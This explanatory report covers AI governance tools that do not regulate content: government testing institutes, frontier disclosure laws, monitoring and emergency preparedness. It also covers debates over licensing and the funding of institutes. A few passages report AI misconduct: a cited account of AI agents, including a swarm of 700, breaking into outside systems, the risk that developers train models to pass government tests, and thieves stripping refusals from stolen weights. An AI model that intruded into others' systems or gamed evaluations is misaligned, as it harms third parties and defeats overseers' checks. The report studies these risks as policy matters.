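# AI policy without content rules: government expertise, frontier disclosure, monitoring and emergency preparedness

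## What the tools are and how they differ from rules on content

AI policy is the set of laws, government programmes and official practices that states use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Some of these are content rules, which govern what an AI system may output, or how people must label or remove that output. Examples include bans on sexual deepfakes and requirements to watermark synthetic images. Governments can also use non-content tools, such as hiring people who understand the technology, requiring developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, tracking how fast the technology improves, and preparing for emergencies. These tools help a government know more or respond faster, and they do not require officials to decide what a model may produce.

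Public debate tends to blur the distinction between rules on content and other AI laws. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research group LawAI, and the press described them all as "AI legislation". The primer sorts the laws by the harm lawmakers meant to address. It puts deepfake bans and watermarking duties under misinformation, and the California and New York statutes on the most advanced models under security threats, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Passing one type of law does almost nothing about the harms the other type addresses.

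### A model that finds software flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that its staff had used the model over a few weeks of testing to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company attributed this to the model's general coding ability, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in it.

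A content rule, such as a ban on outputs that contain working attack code, would give developers a definite requirement. They could train the model to refuse such requests and screen its answers, and some would-be attackers would get no help from it. But a criminal exploiting a flaw and a maintainer repairing it need nearly the same description of it, and the text alone seldom shows which of them is asking. A rule on outputs also does not stop a thief who copies the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and removes the refusals. A labelling duty would do even less, since an exploit marked "AI-generated" works as well as an unmarked one. Neither rule would have given any government notice in March that the model was coming.

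Government experts can test AI models before release. In the US, the government's testing centre does this under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its evaluators can measure what the models are able to do and not just how strongly they refuse.

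Disclosure gives the public some of the same knowledge. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and test results, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out that this was the company's first model card for a model it was not making commercially available. Anthropic chose to publish that much. A disclosure law sets a minimum for companies that would choose to publish less, though it may leave gaps. The main US example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Cyberattacks count where the model carries them out with "no meaningful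 human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This definition may well exclude attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step, the misuse of Mythos that worried people most.

Monitoring would have mattered most in the months before April. An agency that runs the same security tests on each new model can plot the results, and a steep rise might have given software maintainers a reason to start patching early. Preparedness covers the response once flaws are found. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm the ones found and decide which patches go out first (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order came about two months after the model, and a government that had planned ahead would have had the clearinghouse running when the first reports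 arrived.

None of the four tools forbids anything. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, judged that a developer who released a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law. That would still be true with all four tools in place, though they make it more likely that officials know in advance and that someone is prepared to respond. Making such a release illegal would require a different tool, such as mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, which the June order expressly does not authorise, according to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026).

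### The basic terms

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computation to build and that people can adapt to many tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term *frontier model* for the most capable foundation models of the day. "Most capable" is hard for a court to apply, so legislators instead use a compute threshold, which is a set number of operations used in training. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations), including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take nearly four months to reach that number running continuously.

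A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started training a frontier model. SB 53 places its heavier duties on *large* frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The central document in these laws is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written plan for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. The leading companies wrote such plans before any statute required them. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI's plan, for example, covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself.

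A transparency duty requires the developer to publish this information so that academics, journalists and competitors can check its claims, while a reporting duty requires it to inform a government body, which may keep the material confidential. SB 53 contains both. The developer must publish its framework on its website and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models. It must also report critical safety incidents to the office within a deadline. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Winter and Bullock note that publication brings more scrutiny but can expose trade secrets. Confidential reports can be far more detailed, provided that the agency has people able to protect and use them, and they doubt that most state governments do.

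Neither duty establishes that a document is any good. In an independent audit, an outside party checks whether the developer's plan is adequate and whether the developer follows it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. Its backers dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

A government AI institute is a public body that tests frontier models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US centre has had three names. By November 2026 it had changed its name from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

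### Late laws and missing facts

Scholars of regulation call the first difficulty the pacing problem: technology changes faster than legislatures can write and amend statutes. For example, California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a state-of-the-art reasoning model. Winter and Bullock note that DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the final run is only part of what a model costs. Still, the bill's definition of a dangerous model would have looked doubtful within months, and correcting it would have required a new bill.

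Content rules have this problem, but so do the other tools. A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more ability out of less computation. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the state's Department of Technology recommend new definitions. Only the legislature can adopt them, however, because the final text dropped the Attorney General's power to change them by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Expertise and monitoring stay useful longer because a good evaluator can turn to the next model without waiting for a vote. But Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting scarce specialists and setting up secure channels for sensitive data takes years, so a government that begins once the danger is plain will probably be too late.

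People also misjudge exponential growth, which makes the lag worse. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that growth in solar power would level off or fall. During that time, the industry kept growing at roughly 25 percent a year.

The information gap is a separate problem, and faster lawmaking would not close it. The US government funded and helped develop many earlier technologies, so it understood them firsthand. CSET observes that private companies hold the critical information about frontier AI. Officials need to know what a model can do, how its developer intends it to behave, how closely it follows that intent, and what the developer has prepared in case it goes wrong. A handful of firms have most of this information, but even they learn some of it late, because a model can have abilities its makers have not yet discovered.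 Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry.

AI companies lack some of the information they need to test their models, such as the classified weapons data and intelligence about hostile hackers that national security agencies hold. For this reason, the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Legislators writing content rules also lack information. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that those who want to curb addictive chatbots often cannot measure the harm, because the platforms they suspect control the usage data.

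### From 2023 to 2026

Britain set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. That same year, the United States founded a counterpart inside the Commerce Department, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad federal attempt to oversee advanced models. Under the order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and their measures against theft. Winter and Bullock estimated that the rule would require one email every few months from about five companies. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government abandoned the rule.

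California had meanwhile tried to pass a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have created a state board to oversee frontier models. It would also have required developers to guard against others misusing their models, with larger penalties than its successor carries, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a solution based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. That month he asked three senior academics for a report, which became the study by Bommasani and colleagues. They took "trust but verify" as their motto and recommended published information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events.

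California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the new law as his step back from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting. That December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has largely similar requirements. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the two laws as the beginnings of a de facto national standard. By then, Illinois legislators had taken up a related proposal that included annual third-party audits. In the European Union, a Code of Practice under the AI Act calls for more detailed frameworks from developers and a report on each model.

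The Trump administration kept its distance from AI regulation until Mythos, and its June 2026 executive order marked a limited change. The order invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between security officials and opponents of regulation inside the administration. Participation is voluntary. The safety pact that Trump reached with leading AI companies in September is also voluntary, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

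### Where the line runs

Labelling duties are hard to classify. California requires developers of generative AI to build in digital watermarks, and Utah requires chatbots in many settings to identify themselves as synthetic. Both are disclosure laws in the ordinary sense, but they also count as content rules because they prescribe something that the text or image must carry, and an enforcer has to inspect outputs to find a breach. A watermark requirement for every synthetic image is a borderline case, since nobody has to judge what the image means. A required disclaimer on "deceptive" campaign material is much more clearly a content rule, because someone has to judge whether the material is deceptive.

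Frontier laws can change a model's outputs without mentioning them. A developer that assesses its model for help with biological weapons, as SB 53 expects, will usually respond by making the model refuse certain questions. The drafters apparently anticipated this, because they excluded from "catastrophic risk" any information that a person could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a refusal policy written into that framework could become legally enforceable. SB 53 is still a non-content tool because the company chooses the safeguard and the state doesn't specify forbidden answers, though an amendment that listed them would make it a content rule.

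By the same test, CSET's proposal that developers publish the specifications they use to define a model's ideal behaviour is not a content rule. These documents are all about outputs, but the company would still decide their substance. The duty to publish would become a content rule if an official could order changes to the text. Informal pressure is harder to classify, and a statute without content rules does not prevent it. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. No content rule was involved, but the government was plainly trying to change what a model would do.

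Plenty of AI law falls in neither group. SB 1047's duty to prevent misuse was a rule about developers' conduct, as a licensing scheme would be, and Colorado's statute on biased automated decisions regulates how companies build and use systems that affect people's jobs and credit. The four tools do not replace substantive rules like these.

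## Whether to build capacity before writing substantive rules

Among legislators who accept that officials know too little about frontier AI, some would leave the technology alone until they know more, and others would restrict it until its developers show that it is safe. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock instead propose holding off on prescriptive rules for now and spending heavily on the ability to write and enforce good ones later.

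### The argument and its assumptions

The case rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. The term means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight sooner or later.
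4. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

Winter and Bullock infer from this uncertainty that detailed rules written today will probably fail to achieve their purpose. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping just before the personal computer made most of the statute obsolete. Bad rules also tend to stay in force. Because capacity is slow to build, they want governments to pay now for measures that would help in most futures, such as reporting duties, whistleblower protections, model evaluations and expert staff.

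They do not defend the assumption that transformative AI may arrive soon, and address only readers who grant it. Their claim about lead times needs more support, since they list the slow tasks but give no figures on how long it takes to build an agency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reached a similar view when it reviewed a proposed federal framework in June, and called it "a multi-year build". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) makes the weaker claim that governments cannot do the work in days or even months. That would be enough if a crisis can develop that quickly.

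### What the 95 percent step shows

The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock want governments to spend on these measures: an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital. They argue that even if spending on a given measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5 percent would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

A real proposal shows what this requires. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for the federal testing centre. The centre's budget is $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Let B be the benefit if one year's $100 million does help. The spending breaks even when

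0.05 × B = $100 million, so B = $2 billion.

To repay the cost a thousand times over, the expected benefit must be $100 billion, so B must be $2 trillion.

The lower figure doesn't depend on transformative AI, since preventing two incidents at SB 53's billion-dollar threshold would cover it. The higher figure is hard to reach unless AI changes the world economy, so the case for almost unlimited spending depends on the first assumption. The case for spending now depends on the lead-time assumption, because a government that could assemble a competent agency in six weeks could wait until the danger was plain, however high the stakes.

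The 5 percent figure is also less cautious than it looks, because it must cover both the chance that transformative AI arrives and the chance that the money makes a difference if it does. If those chances are 20 percent and 5 percent, the joint probability is 1 percent and the break-even benefit rises to $10 billion.

Spending can also do harm. A new agency might leak developers' secrets or reassure ministers with weak tests. If it is as likely to make things worse as to make them better by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however high the stakes are. Winter and Bullock guard against this by limiting the argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. That is sensible, but someone then has to show that each measure meets this condition, which the importance of AI doesn't establish.

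The calculation's largest omission is the cost of delaying binding rules. It compares spending with not spending, but legislators must also choose between a binding rule now and one later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule available today would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Each year without the rule would then add $10 billion in expected losses, a hundred times the agency's budget. Waiting would still be right if the rule held back more than $10 billion a year in useful innovation, or if it was so poorly targeted that it didn't reduce the risk.

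A government can also hire evaluators and pass a binding rule in the same year, so building capacity does not require holding off on rules. The expected-value argument supports only building capacity. The case for holding off depends on how often early regulation goes wrong, and Winter and Bullock offer a handful of historical cases as evidence of that.

### Whether developers should need permission

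Defenders of permissionless innovation think people should be free to build and release new technology without prior approval. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the institute, contrasts this with a precautionary "mother, may I" approach. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he called the American philosophy "try-first" and the European one "regulate-first". He argued that heavy paperwork favours large firms over small ones, and that Congress's light touch in the 1990s made the United States the leader in digital technology. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would let experimentation proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat".

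Winter and Bullock accept much of this for ordinary technologies. They think overregulating nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they argue that, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, supporters of a hands-off policy on AI are tacitly assuming that AI will never become comparably dangerous.

The two sides largely agree on capacity. Thierer wants the federal testing centre to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and says Congress can give it more authority and funding. The two sides disagree mainly about state laws on frontier models. Thierer wants Congress to displace them promptly, while Winter and Bullock would keep them until a federal replacement exists, because Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023 and might never pass a replacement.

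Supporters of licensing draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If nobody can predict what a model will do, they argue, someone should check it before it is released to the public. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants this vetting to be mandatory because companies can withdraw from a voluntary review at any time. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further and would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, until a federal review process is running. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

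The philosophical argument for precaution is that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that restricting AI in democracies may not lower the overall risk if authoritarian states keep developing it. They add that advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its potential benefits could be as "infinite" as its risks. Both arguments work fairly well against a ban on development, but they are much weaker against the kind of vetting Third Way wants, which may delay a release without stopping the research. Winter and Bullock also acknowledge that a precautionary principle that weighs costs against benefits might be compatible with their approach.

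They also argue that the strictest proposals cannot pass soon, so even people who want them should support building capacity in the meantime. The record to June 2026 supported this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most pro-regulatory state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The argument has weakened since November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A pause is still unlikely, because President Trump can veto bills and the Sanders and Casar bills remain in committee, but mandatory vetting looks less far-fetched than it did in April.

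### Whether private regulators could do the job

Dean Ball's framework for the private governance of frontier AI and *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would both give much of the work to private bodies. In both, according to Bullock (2026), the government certifies private regulators, which compete to offer their services to AI companies, and companies opt in. Private regulators can change their standards faster than a legislature can, and they can draw on the industry's own specialists. The government controls who may regulate, either by licensing regulators in advance or by revoking the licences of those that do it badly.

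Winter and Bullock argue that the government would still need its own experts if private bodies did this work, because both proposals depend on a public office competent enough to recognise a bad regulator. The risk is greatest where companies choose and pay the people who check them. Bullock expects auditors under Illinois's new frontier law to end up competing to give their clients the least trouble. An industry body also cannot compel a company that decides to leave it. ARI, an advocacy group, would let the government gradually transfer the checking to a private market as that market matures, provided the government keeps the authority to act when the market fails.

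I would be hard to find a serious defender of private governance who disputes this much.

Winter and Bullock report that Ball himself acknowledges a role for government. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, introduced their essay as "a third way" between regulating and not regulating.

### Who controls the new powers

Another objection is that a government equipped to intervene will do so too early. Winter and Bullock reply that powers such as evaluating models or protecting whistleblowers are not easily abused, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies.

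A stronger reply is that a government can intervene heavily without much capacity, as it did in June. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. According to Bullock, the government was apparently unprepared, and officials improvised with powers that Congress had never meant for frontier AI. The letter that later lifted the controls gave no criteria for reimposing them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Better information would make a careless order less likely, but it would do little to stop deliberate abuse, and an administration that wanted to punish a company could use a bad test result as a pretext.

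Flexible powers raise a related worry about democratic control. Winter and Bullock want agencies to define terms such as "frontier model", because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. Each delegation moves a decision from elected legislators to officials, and the quickest forms of rulemaking leave out public comment. Winter and Bullock propose keeping the delegations narrow and having Congress and the White House oversee the agencies. They add that an unprepared government is more likely to panic and take over AI development in secret, which would be far less democratic.

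White House oversight does not protect against abuse of power by the White House itself. A commenter on Bullock's July article argued that an expert, independent staff is harder to build because the Supreme Court ruled on June 29 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their programme because of the risk of such abuse. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

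### Where the camps agree

People with opposite expectations of AI support several of these tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *AI 2027* argues that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve very fast. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, sets out what the two sides agree on.

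Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet all five would require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors evaluate the systems, and strengthen whistleblower protections. They also want governments to build the expertise to track AI progress and to watch for rapid improvement that a company keeps secret.

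This agreement fits the break-even calculation, in which a modest budget is justified even with modest expectations of AI, but it doesn't support almost unlimited spending. The Asterisk article also says that AI systems should not be allowed autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and enforcing that would take a substantive rule. The agreement therefore supports Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity more strongly than their case for waiting to write substantive rules.

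Agreement has not yet produced a federal law. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the bill funding the testing centre before the new Congress sits on January 3 (Vedomosti, 2026, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). Preemption is one obstacle. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but opposed the draft because it would displace too many state laws.

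### When preparation is no longer enough

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough. They write that a substantive response could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting".

The part of the condition about risk is arguably met. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems during 2026. In one case, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The harms it lists are intrusions and leaked data, so a reader who takes "manifesting" to mean mass casualties would disagree. Imminence is harder to judge, because Winter and Bullock name no measurement that would settle it. In July Bullock thought AI with extremely serious security implications was possible within two years, which is not quite saying it is imminent. On balance,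 the events of 2026 do not clearly meet the condition, but they come close enough that legislators should be drafting binding rules now.

LawAI, whose staff wrote the paper, has moved some way toward substantive rules. In August its US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, said voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate serious cases (LawAI, 2026). Both measures are still ways to gather information. Bullock went further and asked for clear enforcement powers where an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, which comes close to a binding safety standard.

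A legislature that prefers to wait could pass a statute now that takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. LawAI has proposed this approach and calls the condition an "automatability trigger". In its example, a rule on exporting dangerous models would start after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify which models the rule covered, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each and a cost of no more than $10,000 per model. The trigger would avoid imposing heavy costs too early, but a dangerous model could arrive before there is a cheap way to check it. The sample text also doesn't require the Secretary to make the finding, and LawAI acknowledges that a deregulatory administration could delay it well beyond what legislators intended.

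## Building technical expertise inside government

Governments need officials who can test a frontier model and understand the result if they are to vet models before release, license private auditors and decide when to write binding rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre, CAISI, hire people for this work. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, does it alongside many other duties.

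AISI has far more money than its US counterpart. Congress has given the US centre $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some accounts say $15 million because they add half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times the higher figure, and the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at about eight times the lower one. Both estimates come to $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times the staff, so it has up to twice as much to spend per employee.

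The AI Office is harder to compare because the more than 125 staff the Commission counted in 2025 included lawyers, economists and administrators, and testing models was only part of the office's work. It has a legal advantage over AISI and CAISI, which have to ask developers for cooperation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer and require access to a model for testing. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

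| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | about $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | no comparable figure, given its wider job |
| Staff | more than three times the US centre's | less than a third of AISI's | more than 125 in 2025, in all roles |
| Access to models | voluntary | voluntary | compulsory on request |
| Power to penalise developers | none | none | fines |
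| Main public output | vulnerabilities that developers list in their model cards | no model assessments since June 2026 | guidance and the Code of Practice |

### Mandate and home department

Governments can set up an institute quickly by administrative decision, as Britain and the US did in 2023. Creating one by statute takes longer, but a later government cannot simply cancel it, and specialists may be more willing to leave a good job for an office that will still exist in three years.

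The US centre still has no basis in statute. Its tasks include managing agreements with developers, testing foreign models and coordinating federal agencies on AI risks, but nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. This mattered in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. The centre apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. The decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders.

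Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write the centre's role into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would also require a study of whether the centre should leave its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

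The best argument for keeping the centre in NIST is that NIST regulates nobody, so companies have less to fear from showing it an unfinished model. The argument for moving it is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with finding a product dangerous. Some lawmakers have considered the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Others have considered the State Department or the Pentagon. The draft Great American AI Act would keep the centre in Commerce but take it out of NIST, and would have it license and oversee the private bodies that audit models. That would give the centre more influence, though developers may be more guarded with a body that has power over their auditors.

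### Leadership

A director has to judge technical work, recruit people who could earn more elsewhere, and persuade senior officials to act on bad news. Someone who has just left a frontier company is likely to be good at the first two but has ties to one of the firms being tested.

The Commerce Department chose such a director for the US centre in April 2026: Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House forced him out after four days. Some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

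Most people who have trained a frontier model learned to do it at a handful of companies, so a government that refuses to hire from them will have few candidates. It can instead hire from them and require a new director to sell any shares in the former employer and stay out of decisions about its models. In September 2025, Britain appointed a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, its own signals intelligence agency, as interim director of AISI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Those ties help AISI's findings reach people who can act on them.

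### Pay, hiring and computing

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the House science committee in July that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. A government can respond by exempting some posts from its normal pay scale, offering short tours of duty, or paying outside laboratories to do the work. Special pay is the simplest option, but it can make colleagues on the normal scale resentful, and legislators tend to limit its use. H.R. 9363 caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right number.

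The following example is illustrative, and its salaries and computing costs are assumptions. Suppose the centre spends 30 percent of its budget on computing and secure facilities, and each specialist costs the salary plus 35 percent for benefits, equipment and office space. Then:

number of specialists = (0.70 × budget) ÷ (1.35 × salary)

The ordinary federal pay scale is capped at a little over $190,000. A frontier AI company might offer something closer to $400,000, and many of its researchers earn more.

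| Yearly budget | Left after computing | Specialists at $190,000 | Specialists at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $7 million | 27 | 12 |
| $20 million | $14 million | 54 | 25 |
| $100 million | $70 million | 272 | 129 |

Suppose also that a thorough test of one model takes a month and needs five people each for hacking, biology and autonomous behaviour. A team of 27 specialists could then test only one model at a time, so a second company releasing a model that month would have to wait or accept a less thorough test. A team of 12 could not staff a full test. If computing took 60 percent of the budget, $10 million would pay for only 15 people at the lower salary, leaving nobody to manage agreements or write reports.

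H.R. 9363 authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew that amendment too. Transformer reported that House rules were an obstacle because they keep such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. With that amount, LawAI's Charlie Bullock expects the centre to do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

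The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million, and her party will control the House from January. The sum is small by federal budget standards. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA and several other agencies. The full $100 million would be about an eighth of one percent of that.

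An institute must also decide where to run its tests. If it runs them on the developer's own systems, the model never leaves the company and the institute needs few chips. But the developer may be able to see the questions and could train its next model to pass them. Renting cloud machines avoids this, but the developer has to trust the cloud provider and the institute with the model, its most valuable asset. Government machines in a secure building offer the most control and suit classified tests, though they cost more and take longer to set up. An institute with $10 million will probably have to borrow them from another agency.

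### Secondments and reserves

Kratsios favours tours of duty, in which specialists join the government for a limited time. Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a similar proposal, the BRIDGE AI Act, which Representative Vince Fong introduced in November. It would create a pilot programme to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities, federally funded research centres and private companies into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

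A secondment brings in a specialist with recent knowledge, and it can get around the federal pay scale if the home institution keeps paying the salary. However, someone who expects to return to a company next year has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Because specialists on secondment leave often, the institute also needs permanent staff to maintain its tests, or it will keep having to relearn how to run them. Secondments from universities and national laboratories raise fewer conflicts of interest, though fewer people there have worked on the newest models.

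In a reserve corps, specialists would keep their ordinary jobs but train with the government and be available in a crisis. The main practical requirement is to complete their security clearances beforehand, since a background check can take longer than the emergency. A reserve could supply extra people when several dangerous models appeared at once, but it couldn't replace the staff who test each new model.

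### Access to unreleased models

An access agreement has to settle when the institute gets the model, whether it also gets a version without safeguards, how much it may use the model, who sees the results, and whether it can publish them without the developer's consent. A voluntary agreement is quick to sign, and the company's engineers, who know where the model is weak, usually help willingly. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US centre under voluntary agreements since the Biden administration.

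Either side can also keep a voluntary agreement from the public. In May, while White House officials were completing an executive order on the subject, they told the centre to take down its announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

The result was the June 2 order, Executive Order 14409. Its text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process for powerful new models:

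1. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified test of how well models can carry out advanced hacking.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", meaning one above the test's threshold. The NSA's director decides.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
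4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within its terms. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold. The agencies could still ask to see that model under another arrangement.

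The order gives the existing testing centre no clear role. Commerce has a consulting role, through NIST, in designing the process, but the order does not require the NSA to consult it about whether a model is covered. Some administration officials complained that the order had assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing. According to later accounts, the centre does have a role in the testing process, but the documents that would define that role are not public.

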